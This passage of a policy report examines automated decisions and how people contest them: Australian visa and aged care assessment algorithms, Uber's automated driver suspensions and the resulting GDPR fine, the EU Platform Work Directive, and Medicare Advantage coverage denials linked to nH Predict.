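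His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told Mr D to apply for a new bridging visa, then rejected that application as invalid on the grounds that he had no valid protection application awaiting a decision. He did have one, because the tribunal had sent his case back. The department rejected a second application because nobody had revoked the cancellation. Mr D's employer had meanwhile suspended him, and the family had no income for more than two months. When he complained, the department replied that it could not review a decision once made and that he should not keep making complaints about the matter.

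The department granted a third application, and a feedback unit wrote that his visa status "has been corrected". The department did not apologise, give an explanation or tell him that he could claim compensation. He got all three only through the Ombudsman, who found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department agreed to apologise, tell him how to claim, review how it records tribunal decisions, and examine why the correction took so long and whether it had enough safeguards for this kind of automation.

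Mr D could show that the system was wrong because he had a document that contradicted it. The 964 job seekers had no such document, because nobody had asked the question whose answer would have helped them. Mr D's documents should have settled the matter within days, since the department already had them. But each official he reached compared his request with the record without checking whether the record matched the tribunal's decision. The same incomplete entry could have led to visa cancellations for other people whose appeals the tribunal had split, and the department's review of its procedures matters more to them than its apology to Mr D.

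### The planned law on automated decisions

In 2023 the government agreed to consider the legal framework that the Royal Commission had recommended, including clear ways to seek a review (Brookes, *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*). It also promised to consider a body responsible for safeguards (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities and put the attorney-general in charge (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). By early December, more than three years after the Royal Commission's report, the government appears not to have introduced a bill.

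The delay has already affected job seekers. The 2022 amendment that gave officials their new discretion also required DEWR to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency and freedom from bias in its online employment services. After the Royal Commission reported, the department set aside its draft so that the framework would match the coming government-wide law. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that DEWR had still not adopted the rules, and pointed out that the department could have issued them and revised them later.

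Some smaller changes are further along. By this month, federal agencies must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Maddocks' *Automated decision making* (2026), a law firm's briefing. This gives people general notice, but they would not learn from a privacy policy that software had cancelled their payment. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), instructions for the lawyers who draft federal legislation, warns that Senate committees will examine any provision that lets a computer make discretionary decisions, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. That scrutiny would help with new powers to automate, but it might have missed the 2022 amendment, which created a discretion without mentioning computers in a field where an older provision already allowed their use.

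Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026, after calling for a mandatory framework in a March policy paper, *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026). According to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a website that tracks parliament (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026), the bill would require agencies to assess the risks before automating, tell people about automated decisions and explain them, and keep existing ways to seek a review. It would also create a public register, generally forbid the automation of discretionary judgements, and require that officials be able to override high-risk systems, which assessors using the government's aged care tool cannot do.

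The ban on automating discretion would have added little in the job seekers' case, because the cancellations were already unlawful and the agencies did not realise it. The bill's proposed power for the Ombudsman to audit systems would probably be more useful, because an auditor could have compared the software with the amended statute in 2022 without waiting for an appeal or for DEWR's lawyers to notice. The bill's first and second readings were moved on 7 September, and no vote has been recorded. Bills from independent members seldom pass without the government's support.

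## Australia's aged care assessment tool: a review that cannot overrule the algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, the algorithms in Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) have determined how much government-funded help older people can get at home and how urgently they should get it. Aged care assessors who think a result is wrong are not allowed by law to change it. By contrast, the officials who cancelled job seekers' payments had discretion but did not know it.

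### From answers to a funding level

Suppose Joan, who is 84, needs help at home. A trained assessor visits or phones her, asks about her health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated tests, such as tests of memory or movement. A classification algorithm then assigns Joan to one of eight levels of ongoing support under section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* explains.

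A separate algorithm sets each applicant's priority in Support at Home, the government's main home care program. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2025) tells applicants that people in the urgent category always receive their full funding, while others may start with 60 percent of theirs as interim funding.

Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the classification algorithm. The first concerns what Joan can do for herself, such as washing and dressing. The second concerns how far her needs are already met, perhaps by a daughter who cooks for her. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. It consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a weight estimated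 from earlier data. The Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the equations.

The department says it is not aware of any AI in these assessments, and the algorithm appears to be a fixed set of rules and equations. But Joan still cannot work out her level without the third layer.

A second official, the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision. The delegate must follow the criteria in the Rules, so once the answers are in the system, the delegate can lawfully choose only one level. The delegate may be highly qualified, but this role is close to the token involvement that European data protection authorities do not count as human involvement.

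### How assessors lost the override

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, an article for a consumer guide, that early guidance had promised assessors an override. The department's papers show that officials were working on new guidance in October 2025 and planned to tell the assessment organisations about the new edition of the manual on 31 October, the day before the new system started. The new edition limited overrides to residential care and short-term programs, such as end-of-life care. An assessor who thought Joan needed level 4 could no longer use the override to move her up from level 3.

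The override button stayed in the software, which would still ask for a reason. But the department planned to monitor its use and to raise any use outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. Officials also prepared answers to likely questions. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments, and that assessors would still use their judgement when they filled in the form.

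The officials' reason for the change was that section 81-10 prescribes the criteria for each level, so a delegate who chose another level would be breaking the law. That seems right, and after Robodebt, they had good cause to take the limits of their powers seriously. But the government could probably have included an exception in the Rules, since the Aged Care Act allows them to prescribe procedures as well as criteria.

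The 22,002 assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the data for the department, advised that it was prudent to run a classification system for a while before letting it determine funding. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. Taylor Fry did not review the model or examine whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

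The consultants also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3 percent of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that the department's head later confirmed at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question officials, that nobody had trialled the algorithm in its final form before the rollout. It also emerged at the hearings that officials had not consulted care providers or advocates before removing the override.

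Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* makes two criticisms of the evidence. The first is that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. This is not always true, because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out when an algorithm adds scores together. The second, more serious criticism is that no studies have measured how well the results predict which services people go on to use and how they fare, so nobody can say how good the algorithm is.

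### What a review can change

Joan has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to review her classification. A supporter can ask on her behalf only if registered with the system. The review process takes 90 days, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's transcript *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2 July 2026). An appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that heard the Robodebt appeals, comes much later.

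Whether a review can help Joan depends on what went wrong. If the assessor recorded that she can shower alone when she cannot, a reviewer can correct the answer, and the algorithm may then move her from level 3 to level 4. But if every answer is right and the equations underestimate the combined effect of her illnesses, the Rules still produce level 3. The reviewer apparently has to confirm that result, even if the assessor, the delegate and the reviewer all believe she needs level 5. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, drew much the same distinction in the July interview, when he called the existing review the right way to deal with problems in the clinical assessment and proposed a new route for people whose needs the tool does not capture.

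Liao reports 989 requests for review between November 2025 and about early June 2026, or about 140 a month, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, or about 14 a month. Rae instead compared requests with assessments, and said that only half a percent of the 260,000 assessments between September and March had led to a request. That would be about 1,300 requests, more than Liao's total for the seven months to June, so he may have rounded up or counted differently. His percentage is also lower than the appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, because it includes everyone who was content with the result. It is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong, because people whose answers the assessor recorded correctly have little to gain from requesting a review.

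The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests by early June. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The other 65 finalised requests have no stated result. The department changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or changed. If the 65 missing cases also ended in one of these two ways, the share could be anywhere from 46 to 68 percent.

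People who ask for a review are not typical of everyone assessed, so the high overturn rate does not mean that the algorithm is wrong 59 percent of the time. The same problem recurs with appeals in Medicare Advantage. The rate also leaves out errors that reviewers have no power to correct. If a reviewer corrects the answer about the shower, the case is counted among the 132 changed decisions, but if the reviewer thinks the formula fails Joan and has to apply it anyway, the case is counted among the 92 affirmed ones. Faults in the formula therefore increase the number of affirmed decisions and make the system look better.

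Some people who withdrew their requests may have given up, while others may have got what they needed through a new assessment. The 102 requests without legal standing probably include some from people who missed the deadline or from relatives who had not registered as supporters, and those requests could have had merit.

A review that takes 90 days can also come too late. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* describes John Wilson, a 91-year-old diagnosed with sepsis in September 2025. The system rated him a low priority, and he died before he received any government money for care. His daughter, who had worked in intensive care for 28 years, said she had never seen anything so complicated.

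### From complaints to an investigation of the system

Aged care assessors saw many of the tool's results and could compare them with their own judgement, whereas each person in the Robodebt scheme saw one bill and could easily take it for an isolated mistake. Patient groups could similarly compare results for people with one disease. The tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement, often within a few years. Within months, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026).

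In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate complaints about the assessments, but not the algorithm. MND Australia, the national organisation for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry limited to complaints could miss the central problem. A week later the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described the investigation's subject more broadly, as the use of the tool. The Ombudsman's report covered the law behind the tool, the information the public received and how the department ran the system. The Dutch ombudsman had also gone beyond the original complaint, but did not examine the risk model.

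The complaints had some effect before he reported. On 3 June the government announced that people with motor neurone disease would get urgent priority. This model correction covered only one diagnosis, and people with other fast-progressing illnesses presumably still depended on the general algorithm. Rae had said in March that the tool was doing a good job, but on 4 June he said that he was "not satisfied with the prioritisation mechanism" and had ordered a three-month review of it (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026).

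### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman published his report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives his main conclusion, that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He found that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they consider a result clinically inappropriate. He recommended legislation to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision in such cases, or when a result is not in the older person's best interests.

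He also found that the public information did not adequately explain how assessment answers lead to the result. In his view, the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, though it could hardly have set up the proposed auditing body on its own.

He wrote that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, less than two weeks before the launch, a department official had emailed about the other recommendation, which covered outside scrutiny of algorithms. The official wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". Both descriptions are reasonable, because regression equations are easy to check for anyone who has them, and people outside the department did not have them. Unlike SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet, the department had no competitors to protect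 a formula from. The official's explanation was that the department treated the algorithm for funding residential care the same way.

On 6 October, twenty days before the Ombudsman's report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce assessment results. If they could, an advocate could enter Joan's answers and check whether the software had followed the Rules. This check would not show whether the Rules give Joan enough care. The publication also did not cover the algorithm that sets priority.

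The department defended its preparation by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to change the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The 2024–25 assessments are still useful evidence about the kinds of people who apply, but they can't show what happens when nobody may correct the result, because they predate the binding rule.

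The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. MND Australia therefore got only part of the inquiry it had asked for. The Ombudsman examined the system but left open whether the tool correctly assesses how ill the organisation's members are, which is the question that matters most to them.

### Who should be able to overrule the algorithm

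The Senate voted for an override before the Ombudsman recommended one. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, had introduced the bill. As Liao describes it, qualified assessors could depart from the algorithm's result if they judged it clinically wrong. People would also learn from their decision notice what part the tool had played, and anyone assessed since the launch could demand a new assessment if they thought the result mistaken. The bill combines a right to know with a stronger right to contest. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that it passed the Senate on 2 July, with only the governing Labor party voting against. To become law, it must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

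The department opposes a general override, arguing that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. If assessors could change the level, two people with the same needs might get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. Assessors would also face pressure from families, mostly to raise the result. These are real drawbacks, but a rule that underestimates the needs of people with a particular combination of illnesses will do so every time, and consistency is a weak defence of that error.

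Rae said that Ruston's bill would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and lengthen waiting times by about five months, claims that Egan calls unsubstantiated. These claims are hard to reconcile with Rae's view that the tool fails only a small number of people. The cost could reach billions only if assessors changed a great many results, either because the tool is often wrong or because assessors would be far too generous. Rae presumably feared the second. The department could have tested this by letting assessors record the level they would have chosen, without paying for it, and comparing that with the tool's result. Assessors were already asked for reasons when they used the override button, so the department had most of what it needed to collect this evidence.

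Critics suspected that the purpose was to save money, which Rae had denied in June. In August, an investigation by the ABC's *Four Corners* revealed that the tool had been designed to underestimate need and priority, according to *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026), a statement by the Australian Greens, who had co-sponsored the override bill. Two days after the Greens' statement, the Senate passed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments*.

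The government has offered narrower changes. It first allowed delegates to send an assessment back to the assessor if they find errors in it, which corrects the answers but not the formula. On the day the bill passed the Senate, Rae proposed that delegates who accept the answers but think the result fails the person could refer the case to the head of the department, who would have discretion to decide. Under his proposal, neither Joan nor her family could make a referral. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan "a sensible approach" but asked that independent advocates have a role and that the government clarify how appeals would work.

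The department "noted" rather than accepted the Ombudsman's recommendation of an override, and pointed to this escalation process. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances, apparently the same one, to begin in January 2027. It may work well for rare combinations of illnesses. But if the formula is wrong for a large group, delegates would have to refer those people one at a time to a single office, and the number of referrals would depend on how willing delegates are to question results the department has told them to accept.

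In late November a Senate committee's interim report called for an immediate law change to let assessors override the tool. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the committee's finding that flawed scoring delays care and pushes older people into hospitals or residential homes too early. Yesil, a doctor who works on medical AI, rightly adds that an override would not fix the scoring itself. People whose assessor is too busy or too cautious to intervene would still get the wrong level of care. Recorded overrides would at least show where assessors and the algorithm disagree, which the current review figures cannot.

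The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets classification and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027. When the interviewer asked Rae in July whether people already assessed could use the new route, he said he wanted people to be reassessed regularly. Unless Joan's health had worsened or the Rules had changed, a reassessment would put the same answers through the same formula and give her level 3 again. She would then need a delegate willing to refer her case.

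## Uber drivers in Europe: a collective complaint and an €825 million fine

Joan could at least ask a person to review her case, even if that person could not change the result. Many Uber drivers in Europe say they had nobody to ask when the company closed their accounts. Drivers need a working account in Uber's app to receive trips, so they earn nothing through Uber while their account is deactivated, whether for a few days or for good.

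### What the software did and what drivers learned

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them, and it could suspend an account without a human decision. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, gives two examples of what the software treated as suspected fraud: taking an unnecessary detour that raised the fare, and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low ratings could also lead to a suspension. According to the Dutch data protection authority, drivers whose ratings stayed low sometimes lost their accounts permanently, again without a human decision, though Uber disputes this.

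Suppose Samir, a driver in Lyon, takes a longer route three times in one evening because a bridge is closed. He appears to be padding his fares to software that compares his route with the shortest one. A person who knew about the bridge could clear him in a minute, but Samir would first have to find out that the detours were the problem, and then find such a person.

The messages Uber sent drivers explained little. In their complaint, quoted in *Uber : 825 millions d'euros d'amende pour la suspension automatique de chauffeurs* (Clavey, 2026), the French drivers described the messages as automatic and "strictly identical". *Chez Uber, une machine pouvait couper le revenu d'un chauffeur* (Le Courrier de France, 2026) reports that the reasons could be as vague as "anomaly" or "violation of the charter". It also reports a survey of 813 drivers by their union, INV. Uber had permanently disconnected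 138 of them. Of these, 120 said they had received no warning and 123 said they had been unable to contest the decision.

Drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer a union's survey, so the figure of 138 is weak evidence of how often Uber closed accounts. The answers about warnings are harder to dismiss, because drivers would know whether they had been warned, but they give only the drivers' side.

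Software was not behind every account closure. One union leader told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that Uber disconnected him in 2019 for allegedly harassing and threatening its employees and taking them hostage. He said he had only wanted to defend drivers' rights and had already been threatened with sanctions. The accusation of harassment and hostage-taking must have come from people. A driver who receives only a template message cannot tell whether an algorithm or a manager closed the account.

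### Access requests and the Amsterdam courts

British drivers first tried to find out what Uber knew about them. They went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and relied on the GDPR's right of access and on Article 22. Fortune's *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber's algorithms know* (2020) reported on their case in July. The drivers belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union and had the support of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain and pool their data.

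In one of the cases the Amsterdam District Court decided in March 2021, three British drivers and a Portuguese driver contested the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, Uber's software looked for suspicious behaviour, and two employees of its risk team had to agree before the company deactivated anyone. The court accepted that people had made these decisions, so the drivers could not rely on Article 22. It considered the automatic block before the review too brief to affect them significantly. But it ordered Uber to give two of the British drivers the data that had led to their exclusion, according to the transport news site Pitane Blue.

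In the second case, drivers who wanted fuller access to their data mostly lost. They had asked for files that a computer can process, but the court found that PDF documents were enough, according to a news story on DP Tribune. A PDF will do for one driver checking one record, but Worker Info Exchange would need data it could sort and combine to compare hundreds of drivers. An Uber spokesman said the court had confirmed "meaningful human involvement" in the company's processes.

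The same court did order Ola, a rival company, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. The legal scholars Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised such a right. In another ruling that spring, the court ordered Uber to reinstate dismissed drivers, as reported in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court gave this judgment by default because Uber had not appeared to defend itself, so the ruling did not settle whether software had made the dismissal decisions.

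In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal instead found Uber's reviews to be only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers had received a notice accusing them of fraud but had no personal contact with the company. Uber had also told them that the decision was final and that they could not be reactivated, according to the law firm BDK Advokati. The judges therefore looked at what the two employees had contributed, not just at whether employees were involved. Sarra's official, who confirms the system's result every time, would probably fail the same test.

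The Court of Appeal also classed several routine operations of Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and producing "fraud probability scores". According to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, drivers could demand information about the logic of each. Uber could not withhold relevant information by calling it a trade secret. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, his commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests.

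The drivers had won access to information but did not get their accounts back, and the rulings covered only the few who had sued. The information also came slowly. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply, and the penalties came to €584,000.

### One French complaint and three fines

In France, drivers went to a regulator instead of a court. In 2019 their leader, Brahim Ben Ali, gathered testimonies from 170 other drivers with the help of PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from apps. A driver can't tell from one vague message whether a person wrote it, but drivers who compare their messages and find the same wording have good reason to suspect that the messages were automated.

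The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained on the drivers' behalf to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), a press release from PersonalData.IO, dates the complaint to 2019, while CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates it to 2020 and a supplement to 2021. The dates probably refer to different steps. Because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, the Dutch authority took over the investigation and worked with the CNIL. The Dutch authority had also established how the Dutch benefits office used nationality in its risk model.

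The first fine, €10 million in December 2023, was for hindering the right to know. Uber had offered drivers its guidance notes only in English and had not answered access requests in an easily accessible form, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). The regulator also criticized the digital form for requesting access. Drivers struggled to get data including their routes, their location, the times they were connected, and comments by passengers and the company, according to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024). Samir would need these records to show where he had driven that evening and why. The second fine, €290 million in July 2024, was for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards.

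The third decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the Dutch authority confirmed it four days later. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (through which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate), lists two breaches. Uber took solely automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits, and it did not sufficiently inform drivers that it was doing so. The authority also found that Uber had since stopped both.

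Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, €1.2 billion in 2023. The legal maximum is 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber would have been about €1.78 billion. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine was roughly 46 percent of that maximum. None of the money goes to the drivers, but PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

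### Uber's reply

Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and by October no court had given a final ruling. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review. It also says that it has never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the regulator's finding on low ratings. The word "never" appears in the Reuters report. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, relies on a statement to Reuters but reports that Uber "no longer" closes accounts permanently by software alone, which would come close to admitting the breach. "Never" is therefore more likely to be Uber's position.

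Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate, noting that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, which does look extreme. However, the 126 covers one year out of about five and one of the two grounds for suspension. At the 2021 rate, there would have been about 630 such drivers over the whole period, or €1.3 million each, and that still leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has a fair point that the number of people affected should count, but it needs to say how many there were on both grounds.

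The claim that suspensions were brief may matter more in the appeal. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court considered a temporary block too minor to fall under Article 22. The Dutch regulator has since decided that temporary suspensions count, because a blocked driver cannot earn. The regulator seems right, at least for drivers who depend on each week's fares, but it is not well established how long the suspensions lasted or how long one must last for Article 22 to apply.

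The Amsterdam judges and the regulator also looked at different parts of the process. The 2023 ruling concerned permanent closures for fraud, in which employees took part but added almost nothing. The regulator found that no human took part in suspensions for fraud, or in suspensions and closures for low ratings. Uber's statement that a person reviewed every permanent closure for fraud is therefore compatible with the regulator's findings, but it is a weak defence because the Court of Appeal called such reviews symbolic.

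### What made Uber stop

Uber says it gave up the automated suspensions years ago, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), and CPO Magazine dates the end of the automated flagging to 2022. That was a year before the Court of Appeal's ruling and four years before the fine, so neither can explain the change.

The complaint is a plausible cause. By 2022 it had been with the regulators for about two years, and it concerned this practice. But Uber was also under pressure from other sides. The first Amsterdam rulings were public, and the drivers had appealed. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court had ruled that Uber's British drivers were workers and not self-employed, which made it riskier to dismiss them by software. Uber may also have had commercial reasons, since a driver it suspends by mistake can't carry passengers. Uber has given no public reason, and the dates alone don't show which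 of these reasons mattered.

It is also unclear how much has changed. Uber's current policies include human review and a way to dispute a suspension, but the company gave much the same assurance about its fraud-related account closures in 2021. The finding that the violations have stopped does not show how often reviewers now disagree with the software.

The complaint brought out facts that the lawsuits had not. The drivers in the Amsterdam deactivation case were accused of fraud, so their case could not have revealed what happened to people with low ratings, while an investigation of the whole system could. But the investigation was far too slow to help anyone get back to work. A driver whom Uber suspended in 2018 waited eight years for an official finding that the suspension was unlawful.

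### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is an EU law from October 2024 that deals with most of these problems directly. It covers people who work through apps and websites that organise their work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive is best known for making it easier for these workers to claim employee status, but its rules on algorithms also cover the self-employed.

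Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Uber's software could still flag Samir's detours, but it could not suspend him even for an hour. This would settle the disagreement over temporary blocks. Platforms can object that a real fraudster may go on taking money until an employee reviews the flag, and they will probably need staff on duty at all hours. The reviewers must have the training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

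Article 11 then combines the right to know and the right to contest. It covers decisions that an automated system took or merely "supported", so a platform cannot escape it by having an employee confirm the result. In Samir's case it would work as follows:

- He receives written reasons for the suspension, at the latest on the day it takes effect.
- He can ask for an explanation and discuss the facts with a contact person who has the authority to deal with the matter.
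- He can request a review, and the platform must send a precise and reasoned written reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

In the last situation, the platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including, where appropriate, changing the automated system or ceasing to use it. A person who wins a review under Article 22 of the GDPR has no comparable right to have the system changed. Under the Directive, a single successful objection may therefore be a reason to correct the model. In Samir's case, Uber might have to give its fraud software information about road closures.

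However, the duty applies only if there is a finding that the decision infringed the worker's rights. Whether a mistake about a detour does so will depend on the contract and on national law. The words "where appropriate" also leave room for a platform to reopen Samir's account, call his case exceptional and leave the software unchanged. Neither he nor a court could easily prove from one case that the problem was wider.

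Article 10 partly makes up for this. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how decisions taken or supported by their automated systems affect people, and they must involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or infringements of people's rights, the same duty to act applies. Representatives receive the results, and so do national authorities if they ask. A pattern of wrongly flagged detours should show up in the evaluation even if few drivers complain, as long as the platform looks for it. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines up to the higher GDPR maximum.

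Article 11 excludes "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on reasons and complaints. The exception is meant for self-employed people who sell to consumers through a platform. It may not cover Uber drivers, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service, which may place Uber outside that regulation.

The deadline passed only three days ago, and there will probably be no reliable count of the states that met it until the European Commission starts proceedings against the late ones. In late August, IO+ described the Directive as still being transposed. A bill in the Assemblée nationale presents implementation as a way to relieve the French courts, where labour disputes took over 17 months on average in 2021. In Luxembourg, a text filed with the Chambre des Députés (2026) in February criticises platforms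 for the "opaque" algorithmic tools they use to control workers.

Delay matters more for a directive than for the GDPR, which applies without national legislation. A directive binds governments, so a driver generally cannot enforce it against a private company until the state has written it into national law. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a two-week review that no statute provides. If France is late, Samir can still use the GDPR to demand an explanation and to contest a suspension that software alone decided, but he could not use the Directive to make Uber change the software.

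## Medicare Advantage: most appeals succeed and few people appeal

Older Americans in private health plans already have written reasons, a reviewer who can reverse the decision and a deadline for the answer, all of which Samir may have to wait for France to give him. They usually win when they appeal a plan's refusal to cover their care, but they appeal only about one refusal in nine.

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, which now covers more than half of the people in Medicare, the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer pays for the care. The insurer must cover the same basic services as traditional Medicare, but it keeps what it does not spend, so it gains from refusing treatment whether or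 not the treatment is necessary.

Insurers control spending partly through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before providing a service. Traditional Medicare requires it only for a short list of services. In Medicare Advantage, 99 percent of members need it for some kinds of care, mostly expensive ones.

Suppose Ruth, 82, is in hospital with a broken hip. Her doctor wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Her insurer can refuse to cover the admission, or approve it and stop paying after 16 days, even if she still cannot climb the stairs to her flat.

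### How a prediction could lead to a refusal

The best-known prediction tool in this field is nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, which reviews requests for several insurers and has been part of UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, since 2020. Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

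Even an accurate estimate of this kind can be a bad reason to stop paying. If 16 days is the median for patients like Ruth, half of them need longer. Whether she still needs daily skilled care on day 17 depends on her condition, which the people treating her can examine. The dispute is therefore mostly about how naviHealth's staff use the estimate.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" used for planning. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals, may approve coverage but may not deny it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who study the patient's own records and decide. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, that the tool "is not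 used to make coverage determinations".

The patients suing UnitedHealth say the software replaced the physicians. Potter cites naviHealth documents, obtained by STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and writes that staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of 16 days is less than four hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. A coordinator could then approve a long stay for Ruth, but would need to offset it with shorter stays for other patients.

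The two accounts could both be partly true. A physician may sign every denial while the prediction influences which cases a coordinator refers, and when. The physician's position would then be close to that of Sarra's official, who can depart from the machine's result but has to explain why. The company could help settle the question by counting how often naviHealth's physicians approved more days than the tool predicted.

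### From the insurer to a federal court

If the insurer refuses Ruth's admission, it must tell her why in writing and explain how to appeal. The appeal can then go through five levels:

1. The insurer reconsiders. If the refusal was about medical need, a physician who took no part in it must make the new decision.
2. If the insurer still refuses any part of the request, it must send the case to an independent review entity, an outside contractor of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Ruth does not have to ask for this.
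3. An administrative law judge hears the case.
4. The Medicare Appeals Council, a body within the health department, reviews the judge's decision.
5. A federal district court can review the Council's decision.

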